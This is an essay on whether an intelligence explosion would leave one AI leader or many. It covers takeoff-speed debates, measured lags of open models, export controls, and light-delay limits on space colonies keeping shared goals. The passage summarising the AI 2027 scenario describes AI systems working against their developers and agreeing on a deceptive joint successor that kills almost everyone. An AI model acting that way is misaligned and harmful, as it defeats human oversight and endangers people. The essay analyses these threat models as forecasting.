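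The facts behind this argument have changed. The leading models now have broadly similar designs and can pass on knowledge in ordinary text. Systems from several companies also do part of the work of AI research, and none of the companies is far ahead of the others. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top score on a broad index of capability, and Google's best model was closer to the front than it had been since February. Hanson expected this more diffuse pattern, but it does not settle the dispute, because Yudkowsky's claim is about what happens once AI systems do nearly all the research, and people still do much of it.

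In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky gave a different reason to expect a single winner. He suspected that a moderately well-funded project could buy as much effective thinking as civilization applies to the relevant problems. If a brain performs 10^16 operations a second, seven billion brains perform nearly 10^26, which seems far too much for one project to match. Yudkowsky discounted this total because most people are not scientists, and scientists sleep, spend years at school, repeat each other's work and communicate slowly through speech.

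This may explain how one AI could overtake human researchers, but not how it could overtake other AIs, because a rival system three months behind would also need no sleep or schooling. Yudkowsky also argued from evolution that if intelligence became steadily harder to improve, other species should have nearly caught up with humans. But species cannot adopt each other's genes the way laboratories adopt each other's ideas. The example shows how far a leader can get when there is almost no spillover, and the dispute is about how much spillover there would be between AI projects.

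In *I Still Don't Get Foom* (2014), Hanson accepted that machines would eventually do almost every mental task better than people and that growth might be uneven. But he still found it implausible that a project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could go from weaker than one person to stronger than everyone within weeks. Yudkowsky later acknowledged that deep learning had advanced sooner and more generally than the view he had defended against Hanson implied, but he still expected a sharp takeoff.

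Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how the argument continued with the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano expects that before anyone builds an AI that transforms the world, someone will build a slightly worse one that is already very valuable. Competitors would then invest heavily, leaving few easy gains for a small project to find. Yudkowsky replies that some abilities have thresholds, as when a modest change to ape brains led to civilization.

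### Three feedback loops and who controls them

How far one project can get on its own also depends on what it needs from others. In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops, in which AI can write better software for AI, design better chips, or, with robots, build more chips. They expect AI to automate these in that order, because software work is entirely virtual and laboratories already have the data to automate it, while building a chip factory needs many kinds of physical labour.

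| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a leading model | 50% | 10^12 times |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and print new chips | 65% | 10^6 times |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | 10^5 times with energy on Earth |

A loop accelerates if doubling the research effort more than doubles the result, because the next doubling then takes less time. For software, Forethought estimates that each doubling of effort produces about 1.2 doublings of progress, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.6. The chance of acceleration rises to about 75 percent when the software and chip technology loops work together, and to about 90 percent when all three loops do. These percentages are rough and leave out obstacles such as regulation and war.

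A software-only intelligence explosion would concentrate power the most. The owner of the largest stock of chips and the best algorithms could run it without anyone else's help, so power might end up with one country or even one company. The United States is the most likely place for this, since it has most of the chips and leading developers.

If the explosion also needs better chips, the leader depends on companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which could demand a share of the benefits. If it needs many more chips as well, power spreads further, to the mining, construction and energy industries. Countries that can expand industry quickly, such as China and the Gulf states, would matter more.

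However, buyers can depend on a supplier that does not share its technology. The Dutch company ASML sells machines for printing chips without teaching its customers how to build the machines, and governments can stop it from selling to some countries. A long supply chain can therefore keep its members together while excluding everyone else.

The order of the loops also matters, because the most concentrated one probably comes first. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software improves a millionfold or more within months, and the resulting AI then shortens the delays in chip-making. By the time the leader needed other countries, it would have an enormous advantage over them. In another scenario, software stalls after a thousandfold improvement, and further progress has to wait for new chips. A rival three months behind could then catch up in software while the leader was still waiting for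 its factories.

### Could one country or company go it alone?

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* found that a leader would need more than half of world output and would have to stop its technology from spreading. No country is self-sufficient, so cutting off trade would be expensive. The United States, for example, would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could make more advanced chips. If cutting off trade reduced output to a third of its previous level everywhere, a country that began with more than half of world output would still have more than half. If its economy later doubled every few weeks, it could recover the loss quickly. Threatening to cut off trade might also win the country a trade deal that let it pull ahead without doing so.

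A victorious bloc might itself break up. If 100 people have equal shares of the economy, 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Forethought thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc of countries together, and that a single country's government can prevent part of its economy from breaking away. On this view, whether a region stays unified depends on its politics, even when its members have the same technology and no delay between them.

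A single company would find this harder, because it would need factories and machines as well as AI. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. A company that acquired $1 trillion of it and doubled that every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. Forethought originally expected such capital to double about once a year soon after AGI, which would be far too slow. It later thought faster doubling more plausible after a software explosion. The company would also have to keep its monopoly on the best AI for those nine months without its government intervening. But a company is easier to coordinate than a country, so it could more easily refuse sales that would help its rivals catch up.

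### How far behind are the followers?

On December 3, 2026, Raschka measured a 93-day gap between the best closed models and the best open one, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The gap had been 64 days when that model's weights came out a month earlier. Among earlier open models, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. These gaps at release show no clear trend. The gap grows between open releases because a published model doesn't change while closed developers keep releasing new ones.

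Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. The software nonprofit Mozilla puts it at 4.4 months, based on the length of task a model can complete half of the time. According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla also estimates that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in roughly a year. That projection seems too simple, because followers that learn from a leader have a harder time once little is left to copy.

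The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry found in October 2026 that the best open model for such work, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu, scored about as well as the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the earlier GLM-5.2. The model matched a closed model released four months before it on narrow tasks, but only one released seven months before it on longer simulated attacks. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months for earlier open models, so the lag seems to have shrunk.

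The measured lag of open models depends about as much on the choice of test as on the choice of model. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Developers may tune their models to public tests or accidentally train on the questions, so the shorter figures could make followers look closer than they are in practical work.

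All these figures also leave out models that the leaders have not released. If a laboratory uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, a rival that is three months behind the public version is six months behind the laboratory.

### What the same lag becomes when growth is faster

The next table shows how far ahead of a follower a leader is for a given lag. It assumes both grow at the same rate and the lag stays constant. The last row uses Forethought's guess at the highest speed AI progress might reach, with effective compute doubling about once a day, 100 times as fast as now.

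| Growth in capability | 0.1 seconds | One week | Three months | Six and a half months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | 7 parts in a billion | 1.05 times | 1.8 times | 3.5 times |
| Tenfold a month | 9 parts in 100 million | 1.7 times | 1,000 times | 3 million times |
| Twofold a day | 8 parts in 10 million | 128 times | Limit reached first | Limit reached first |

A 1.8-fold lead is an ordinary competitive advantage, but a 1,000-fold lead might let the leader do things that no rival could understand or resist. If its software doubled in capability every day, the leader would reach Forethought's estimated limit on software improvement in 40 days, so a follower three months behind would get none of these improvements until the software explosion was over.

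In these forecasts, institutional factors separate the developers: what they keep secret, which chips they can buy, and how long they need to rebuild what they learn. Signal delays are too short to separate them. The first column gives the growth during the time a signal takes to reach the other side of the Earth, which is less than one part in a million even at the highest growth speed.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, made the same point in *On Kimi K3*. He judged Kimi K3 to be at least four months behind, with a median guess of six. He wrote that this was fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now", so a follower can lag by fewer months and still fall further behind in ability.

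The lag might shrink as growth speeds up. If growth rose from tenfold a year to tenfold a month while the lag fell from three months to about a week, the leader would still be only 1.8 times ahead. Faster AI could shorten the technical parts of the lag, such as the time a follower needs to train a model. Other parts depend on a company's decision to publish or a government's decision to allow exports. Those decisions need not speed up when AI research does, and an owner who sees the stakes rising may decide to share less.

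### What makes the lag longer

Developers can withhold their best models. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks without human help, and gave access only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that about five months later Zhipu released GLM-5.3, which also has strong cyberattack abilities. The restriction gave defenders a head start, but it kept the ability in one company for less than half a year. The paper was published on Anthropic's site, and the company has an interest in how people see its Chinese rivals, but Barry also measured a lag of months.

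There is also some direct evidence about unreleased models. In 2026, OpenAI published how well its successive models predict unseen text, a basic measure of what a model has learned before its later training. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the results show a further gap between OpenAI's best public model and its next internal one. The figures don't include OpenAI's methods, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that they would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. He thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

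Export controls restrict what a follower can do with an idea. The United States, for example, limits sales of advanced AI chips to China. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in another issue of *The Epoch Brief*, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Part of that difference would exist without controls, because American companies have also spent more.

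A rough calculation suggests that ideas spread more easily than chips. At tenfold growth a year, a sevenfold shortage of computing power would put a developer about ten months behind if nothing else mattered. The best Chinese models are only three to seven months behind on most of the measures above. The spread of ideas could account for the difference, although American computing power is also divided among several companies, which use much of it to serve customers instead of training models.

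### What makes it shorter

Publication is the simplest way to shorten the lag. Moonshot AI released the weights of its Kimi K3 model along with a technical report and some of the software it uses to run the model, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. Moonshot claims the new design gets 2.5 times as much intelligence from each unit of computing power. Anyone can now study the design, including the American companies Moonshot is trying to catch.

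Even an announcement can help followers catch up. When OpenAI presented o1, its first reasoning model, it published a graph showing that answers improved when the model had longer to think. Forethought says that this alone made similar systems much easier to reproduce. Followers still had to find a method, but they knew one existed and roughly where to look.

A developer can also train its model on a rival's answers, a method called distillation. Mowshowitz thinks that distillation from Anthropic's Claude clearly contributed to Kimi K3 but was far from the whole explanation. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 was close to the leading models on popular benchmarks but far behind them in mathematics and cybersecurity, which may be a sign of distillation. If so, this kind of spillover is incomplete, because it transfers what a model commonly says more easily than its ability to solve long, unfamiliar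 problems.

Staff who change jobs take unpublished knowledge with them. Several members of Engelbart's team moved to Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where their ideas had far more influence than they had under Engelbart. The reader who replied to Forethought argued that knowledge could stop spreading this way if AI systems replaced the researchers.

Stealing the leader's model weights would be the fastest way for a rival to catch up, because the weights contain everything the model has learned. But the rival would get only one version of the model, and it would immediately start to fall behind unless it stole again or had the chips and methods to produce the next version.

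### Two national projects

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a race in which theft plays a large part. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads China's best developer, DeepCent, by about six months. China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power. Its government merges Chinese companies' research into one national project and concentrates new chips at a single site. Early in 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's best model.

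By the autumn, China is only about two months behind, but progress has become much faster. Hundreds of thousands of copies of OpenBrain's newest AI do the company's research, and a year passes for them every week, so a two-month lead amounts to almost nine years of their work. The Americans discover that this AI may be working against them and must decide whether to slow down and risk the lead. The scenario has a separate ending for each choice.

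Neither ending leaves two lasting takeoffs, because in both the rival AI systems negotiate and design a joint successor that the two governments accept. If the Americans race ahead, the agreement is a deception, and the joint system eventually kills almost everyone. If they slow down, they regain control of their own AI, and the joint system enforces a peace treaty. In the scenario, a split between countries is temporary because two powerful systems can gain more from a bargain than from a war. Its authors consider this story plausible, but it is not evidence that such bargains would happen. It also assumes that each side can verify what it is agreeing to, which would be much harder if the two systems had very different designs.

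The United States and China have actually agreed to far less. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that a September summit produced plans for regular talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China's account referred to keeping AI under human control.

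None of this involves sharing technology, so it should do little to shorten the lag directly. An incident channel could still spread warnings quickly, even between countries that share nothing else. An agreement to slow down could also keep countries closer together. If growth fell from tenfold a month to tenfold a year, the leader in the table would be 1.8 times ahead instead of 1,000 times, although the follower would still be three months behind.

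### Forecasts of slower or more diffuse change

Many forecasters doubt that a lead in AI research would become a comparable lead in anything else. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume it will lead to superintelligence.

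If they are right, using a three-month-old model would make little difference to a hospital or ministry that takes five years to reorganise. The important differences between regions would come from how well they used AI, as happened with many technologies in the twentieth century. Those differences could be large, but they would develop over years, giving regions time to learn from each other.

This argument is weaker for AI research. A laboratory can use its own inventions without having to persuade other institutions, such as hospitals, to adopt them, and software results are often easy to check. A software-driven intelligence explosion could therefore happen inside a few companies while the rest of the economy changed slowly.

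Ege Erdil doubts that software alone could produce an intelligence explosion. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), he argued that AI research also needs experiments, and that more researchers, human or artificial, cannot fully make up for a lack of computing power to run those experiments. In a debate on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that produced AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

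A delay until 2040 would not by itself make the outcome more unified, since a late explosion could be as sudden as an early one. Erdil's reason for expecting the delay matters more. If progress depends on computing power, a developer has to keep buying chips and electricity from others, and a secret algorithm gives it a smaller advantage. But a region that owned most of the chips could still pull ahead, even if every other region knew exactly how it was doing so.

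## Expansion into space: light delay and the copying of goals

On Earth, secrecy and export controls separate AI developers much more than light delay does. Between stars, light delay would be the main obstacle to staying unified, since a reply from even the star nearest the Sun would take more than eight years. If an intelligence explosion led to settlements in space, they would soon be too far apart to think as one mind, and at greater distances they could not share new technology in time or answer to one government. Shared goals might survive much greater distances, because settlers could take a copy of the goals with them.

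### Minds built around stars and black holes

In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed that an advanced civilization might surround its star with structures that collect the light. A swarm of computers built this way might work as a single mind. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (Curtis, Adams and colleagues, 2026), which follows a meeting at MIT on such "Dyson Minds", estimates the signal delay in a swarm around a Sun-like star at about ten minutes. A system that writes a hundred tokens a second would write 60,000 in that time, so the whole swarm could hardly follow a single train of thought. It could still easily share technology, because little changes in ten minutes at present growth rates.

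The workshop concentrated on the giant black holes at the centres of galaxies. Gas falling into one can shine far more brightly than any star, but signals would take days to years to cross a swarm around it. Curtis and colleagues think delay may matter more than power in determining whether the swarm is one intelligence or a loose federation.

A designer would have to trade power against communication delay. Computers in space can cool themselves only by radiating heat, so they must stay far from a bright source. Around a black hole of a million solar masses that is swallowing gas at close to the maximum rate, a swarm of computers at room temperature would have to orbit about 3.3 light-years out, and a message would take more than six years to cross the swarm. The black hole at the centre of the Milky Way is so dim that computers could orbit at roughly 100 times the distance from the Earth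 to the Sun. A message would then cross the swarm in a little over a day, but the swarm would have millions of times less power.

Limited bandwidth would separate the parts further. Curtis and colleagues estimate that a good radio channel carries a few gigabits a second. At that rate, sending a zettabyte (a billion terabytes) would take about 30,000 years. In a swarm 3.3 light-years in radius around a black hole of ten million solar masses, carrying the data around a full orbit on a storage device would take about as long. Distant parts could exchange urgent news within years, but they would need many channels to keep complete copies of each other's knowledge.

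The workshop's answer resembles Sandberg's hierarchy, with fast local thinking and slower layers that combine the results. Curtis and colleagues also suggest that each region could evolve its own solutions and swap them when orbits bring regions close together. Different local conditions would keep the solutions varied, which helps in searching for better ones, but they would also make the regions' goals diverge if the goals could evolve too. A coherent mind would need continuity of purpose over the tens of thousands of years it took to build. The alternative they describe is an ecosystem of minds that cooperate and compete. They don't estimate which is more likely.

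### A galaxy of many cultures

The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across. Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, argue that no single culture could span it. Some explanations for the absence of alien visitors assume that a whole species behaves alike for its entire history, an assumption they call the "monocultural fallacy". In their view, a culture depends on coordination and sometimes coercion, and distance makes both harder. They consider a shared culture impossible once messages take a large part of a lifetime to arrive, or much longer than a culture takes to change.

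They write that an interstellar Napoleon could not hope to rule beyond "one light-lifetime", the distance light travels in a lifetime. For a lifetime of 80 years, that radius contains roughly 8,000 of the galaxy's more than 100 billion stars. For minds running a million times faster than humans, 80 subjective years last 42 minutes, and the light-lifetime reaches only from the Sun to about Jupiter. Cannell's doubt about fast singletons rests on the same reasoning at a smaller scale.

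Wright and colleagues call the result a supercivilization, a large set of distinct cultures that resemble each other only because of their common origin. Because stars move, these cultures would also mix rather than stay in separate regions. In one deliberately pessimistic calculation, ships travel at 30 kilometres a second, can reach stars up to 33 light-years away, and leave each settlement only once every 10,000 years. Settlers still fill the galaxy within a billion years, because the motion of the stars keeps bringing new ones into range. Wright and colleagues compare the process to the mixing of a gas. Two settlements with a recent common ancestor could end up on opposite sides of the galaxy, while neighbouring settlements might descend from lineages that had been apart for a hundred million years.

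Separation can help a civilization survive. One proposed explanation for why we have not detected other civilizations in the galaxy is that exponential growth must run into the t³ limit on resources, after which a civilization's shared economy collapses everywhere at once. Wright and colleagues reply that settlements around different stars would be too independent to collapse together.

Their main historical comparison is with the early humans who left Africa in tribes too scattered to share a culture. The comparison suits people, who die and are succeeded by children with different views. An AI system that doesn't age may have no light-lifetime at all, in which case the argument has to depend on how quickly the system's views change.

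### Where signals can no longer return

Settlements around two stars in the same galaxy can in principle exchange messages for as long as both have power, however slow the messages are. The accelerating expansion of the universe limits communication between distant galaxies. Light that leaves a place today can only ever reach places that are now within about 16.6 billion light-years of it. The boundary beyond which no signal from a given place can ever arrive is called a causal horizon.

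Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, treats the 16.6 billion light-years as a budget. Distances are those of today, with later expansion factored out. Settlers who travel to a galaxy at distance R, at a fraction v of the speed of light, use up R/v of the budget, because light could have gone that far in the meantime. Every signal between the new colony and the home galaxy then uses up R. If n signals are possible one after another, starting with one from the colony,

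R/v + nR = 16.6 billion light-years

For example, settlers who travel at half the speed of light to a galaxy 2 billion light-years away use 4 billion of the 16.6 billion on the journey. The remaining 12.6 billion is enough for six signals, three in each direction. If the galaxy is 6 billion light-years away, the journey uses 12 billion, and the remaining 4.6 billion is too little for even one signal home.

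If settlers spread in all directions at a fraction v of the speed of light until they can go no further, the share of their galaxies that can exchange at least n signals with home is 1/(1 + vn)³, by Olson's formula. Half of the galaxies can never signal home if v is about 0.26, and seven eighths can't if v is close to 1. The table applies the formula to four speeds.

| Expansion speed | Final radius (billion light-years) | Can never signal home | Can signal home but never get a reply | Can signal home and get a reply |
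|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 1.7 | 25% | 17% | 58% |
| 26% | 4.3 | 50% | 22% | 28% |
| 50% | 8.3 | 70% | 17% | 13% |
| Close to 100% | 16.6 | 88% | 9% | 4% |

Faster expansion enlarges the region from which signals can reach home. That region is about 14 times as large at nearly the speed of light as at 26 percent of that speed, but the civilization gains even more territory from which signals can't reach home.

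A colony that can never signal home can still receive messages from there if they were sent early enough. In the example of the colony 6 billion light-years away, the home galaxy could keep sending instructions and new discoveries long after the settlers had left, but no reply would ever reach it. Colonies cut off from home could also talk to their neighbours for a very long time.

| Two places | Signal delay at today's distance | Number of signals that expansion allows |
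|---|---|---|
| Parts of a swarm around a Sun-like star | 10 minutes | No limit |
| Opposite edges of the Milky Way | 100,000 years | No limit |
| The Milky Way and Andromeda | 2.5 million years | No limit |
| The Milky Way and NGC 300, the nearest large galaxy outside our own group | 6 million years | About 2,770 |
| The Milky Way and the Perseus–Pisces supercluster | 230 million years | About 70 |

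Gravity holds our group of galaxies together against the expansion, which is why the first three rows have no limit. Physics therefore forces a permanent break only between groups of galaxies. Any split inside a group, or between groups that can still exchange signals, would depend on how minds and societies behave. The horizon depends on the standard model of cosmology, and it would recede or vanish if the acceleration of the expansion faded enough.

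Goals affect who would settle the region beyond contact. Olson points out that a superintelligence that cared only about its home galaxy would gain nothing from colonies that can't send anything back, so it should stop expanding where contact ends. Expansion would continue if the settlers of each new galaxy had their own reasons to settle the next, even if those reasons changed along the way.

### Copies that need no messages

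Colonies that never hear from each other might still behave alike if they all started with the same goals and kept them. Nick Bostrom's idea of a singleton, described in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), is broad enough to include this. It requires a top-level decision-making agency that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major features of its territory, such as taxation. A world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could each qualify, even if it contained many groups with conflicting aims. A government of the Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach.

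Bostrom also allows for singletons with no central authority. All advanced cultures might come to accept the same fundamental values, or a moral code might spread because it requires its followers to favour one another. By this standard, a thousand galaxies with identical goals could form one singleton. But Bostrom adds that many singletons could exist at once if they were too far apart to affect each other, in which case the galaxies would count as a thousand singletons. Whether their goals would stay identical matters more than how many singletons they count as.

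*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that goals could be preserved for millions and plausibly trillions of years. Written rules preserve goals badly because their writers can't be consulted about new situations. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never imagined. An institution with human-level AI could store minds that understood its purpose and run a fresh copy whenever it needed a ruling.

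Digital storage can be almost perfectly reliable. Suppose that each copy of a bit has a one in a thousand chance of damage before the next check. With a majority vote among three copies, the chance of an error is about 3 in a million, and with seven it is about 3.5 in 100 billion. This works as long as the copies fail independently, so an institution would keep them in different places, where no single accident could destroy them all.

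Error correction does not prevent changes in goals that come from thinking. As a mind learns about the world, it may gradually come to understand its goals differently, even if every bit is processed correctly. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could regularly reset its AI systems to a tested state and have copies that had learned less supervise those that had learned more. For an important decision, it could start several fresh copies, present the evidence to each in a different order, and let them compare conclusions. If they still disagreed, it could choose a safe option and avoid the subject in future. A very cautious institution might stop philosophical or even technological progress altogether.

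Each space expedition would carry the goals, these procedures, and an agreed method for settling differences if two branches met again. Finnveden and colleagues are confident that goals could be stored, but less sure that drift could be prevented in minds that learn. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. They argue that this is feasible but say little about whether anyone would choose it.

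Isolation could even help a colony's regime last. Foreign invasion has ended many governments, and Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan's view that Soviet officials lost faith partly because they could see richer and happier societies abroad. A colony that no visitors or foreign news could reach would face neither threat. But it would also lose a protection against bad government. Bostrom notes that neighbours can overtake a badly run state, intervene in it or show its people that something better is possible.

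### Differences that exact copying leaves in place

Finnveden and colleagues would prefer a central source to interpret a complicated goal, because one ruling could bind everybody. They expect that if each part of the institution interpreted the goal for itself, the parts would be more likely to acquire slightly different values and perhaps come into conflict. But distant colonies would have to interpret the goal themselves, because a colony that sent a question to the far side of the galaxy would wait 200,000 years for the answer.

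Suppose every colony aims to protect all persons, and two of them must decide whether a stored but inactive copy of a mind counts as a person. Both might reason carefully and reach opposite answers. An agreed procedure could settle the question when their descendants met, but by then one colony might have deleted billions of stored minds that the other would have protected as persons. I would call this drift only in a loose sense, since neither colony has abandoned its goal.

 

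Colonies with identical goals can also behave differently because their circumstances differ. A colony with plenty of energy and one that is short of it will pursue the same aim in different ways, though they would probably agree if they could talk. Goals that refer to their owner are a more serious problem. Finnveden and colleagues observe that copies of a human brain could end up in conflict because each would care about its own happiness. Two colonies with exact copies of the goal "protect this colony" could likewise become enemies.

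Copying also preserves mistakes. A majority vote among the copies can correct a random fault in one of them, but it cannot correct a goal that the founders misstated, because every copy has the same error. The founders could send a correction after the settlers, even to colonies that could never reply, but they could not check that it had worked. A colony that accepted corrections would also need to be sure that nobody could forge them.

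### Competition and value drift on the frontier

Value drift is the gradual change of goals over generations, or within a mind as it learns. Robin Hanson expects competition to push it in a particular direction. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) argues that if nothing travels faster than light, selection may eventually determine how colonists at the frontier behave. Those who launch more ships, or faster ones, claim more of the empty systems, and their descendants tend to inherit their habits. On the Extropians list, Hanson (2003) wrote that nobody could take over from evolution in the long run without unified control of the universe. Hanson (2008) later argued that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era, so he doesn't treat unrestrained competition as certain.

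Selection needs inherited differences, and exact copying would supply very few, so the number of times settlers pass on their goals matters. Sandberg (2018) notes in *Space races* that Hanson's model has short journeys and many generations, which gives evolution plenty of opportunity to act, whereas settlers who fly directly to distant galaxies need only a few generations. For example, crossing the Milky Way in steps of 10 light-years takes 10,000 generations. If each generation had a one in 10,000 chance of altering the goals, about 63 percent of lineages would have changed at least once by the far side, compared with 0.01 percent after a single direct flight.

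Competition also favours a goal only if it helps its holders compete. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that AI systems might be equally capable whatever their final goals. A colony that wanted to fill its galaxy with art could then expand as fast as one that wanted only to expand, provided it made the art later. Colonies that insisted on making art immediately would expand more slowly.

A few failures might still change the outcome. Hanson's *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* argues that a single group that escapes control and expands aggressively can undo the restraint of all the others, and that the danger grows with the number of colonies and the distance between them. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) goes further and calls it a statistical inevitability that some star system will go badly wrong, given billions of galaxies whose cultures slowly diverge. Among a billion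 galaxies, a failure rate of one in a hundred million would produce about ten failures. "Inevitability" is too strong if Finnveden and colleagues' safeguards work, because they are meant to make the rate far lower, but nobody has tested them over even a century.

### Rules that have to travel with the settlers

Governments usually punish failures, but distance makes punishment almost useless. An essay in Nautilus compares a cosmic government to police who arrive three weeks after a robbery. If an aggressor conquered a galaxy, its neighbours might take millions of years to find out, and each would have reason to let others commit the resources needed to respond. Stationing troops in advance doesn't solve the problem. A reader of Hanson's post asked why a garrison 25 light-years away, whose replacements would take generations to arrive, should keep obeying orders.

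Forethought proposes that every probe carry a superintelligent enforcer called a "nightwatchman", after the philosopher Robert Nozick's minimal state, which would remain more powerful than anyone in the colony. It would enforce a short list of rules against seizing other people's territory, endangering the universe and causing suffering on an enormous scale. No further probe could leave without a copy of it. Colonists could otherwise live as they liked, so cultures could vary across the galaxy while the same rules applied everywhere.

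The nightwatchmen would depend on the same copying of goals and share its weakness. If they all had the same design, a single bug could endanger every colony. Using several designs would avoid a common failure, but each additional design would raise the chance that at least one is flawed and lets its star system go rogue. Forethought would probably oppose the plan if nobody could guarantee that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the agreed rules. It also suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the expansion of space had separated the galaxies, because a disaster in one could no longer spread to others.

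Hanson expects governments to prefer the simpler solution of restricting settlement. A world government that had learned to manage competition, population and value drift at home would see independent colonies as a threat to that control. It might ban interstellar settlement beyond the distance it could govern, which would keep civilization unified but small.

Both policies need an authority that can stop unauthorised ships before the first ones leave. If an intelligence explosion on Earth had already produced several rival powers, each might send out settlers with its own goals, and exact copying would preserve the division. Finnveden and colleagues give this as an example of lock-in, in which independent groups send colonization waves in different directions and coordination between them becomes permanently impossible.

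### What distant regions could still trade

Regions with different goals could still gain from trade. The economist Paul Krugman worked out some of the rules for such trade in *The Theory of Interstellar Trade*, a paper he wrote in 1978 as a joke, but with sound economics. A merchant who ships goods to another planet ties up money that could have earned interest at home, so the goods have to sell for enough to cover the lost interest. Krugman shows that this interest depends on the time that passes on the planets, not on the ship. At 99 percent of the speed of light, a crew would age about seven months on the way to the nearest star, but the merchant would have to cover more than four years of interest.

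Krugman's second result, which Sandberg applied to computing economies, is that interest rates on the two planets should become equal. A merchant who has sold a cargo on the second planet can invest the money there before buying goods for the return journey. If rates were higher there, merchants would leave their money invested longer, until the difference disappeared. The result assumes that investors can correctly forecast prices over the whole voyage, which would be hardest when one planet was going through an intelligence explosion.

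Fast growth would make most of this trade unprofitable. At 3 percent interest, goods that took 4.2 years to arrive would have to sell for 13 percent more than they cost, before freight. If the economy doubled every year and interest rates kept pace, they would have to sell for about 18 times their cost. Across the galaxy, even an interest rate of 0.01 percent a year would raise the required price to about 22,000 times the cost. Trade over such distances would be profitable only after growth had almost stopped.

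Sending information takes far fewer resources than sending goods, but information also loses value on the way if the receiver is advancing quickly. A chip design from a region at the same level would be obsolete on arrival, but a mathematical proof would still be true, and so would a record of something only the sender could observe. These are easier to give away than to sell, because the sender can't take the message back if the receiver doesn't pay.

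Forethought describes a trade in which only the agreement has to travel. Someone on Earth uses part of their resources for what a partner in the Andromeda galaxy values, and the partner does the same for them. Each may be able to provide what the other wants with fewer resources than the other would need, but either can cheat. If the partner cheated, the person on Earth would keep their side of the bargain for some two million years before finding out. A nightwatchman in each galaxy could inspect the work and enforce the contract on the spot, if both partners trusted its design. If the partner were in a galaxy whose signals can never reach Earth, the person on Earth would never learn of the cheating.
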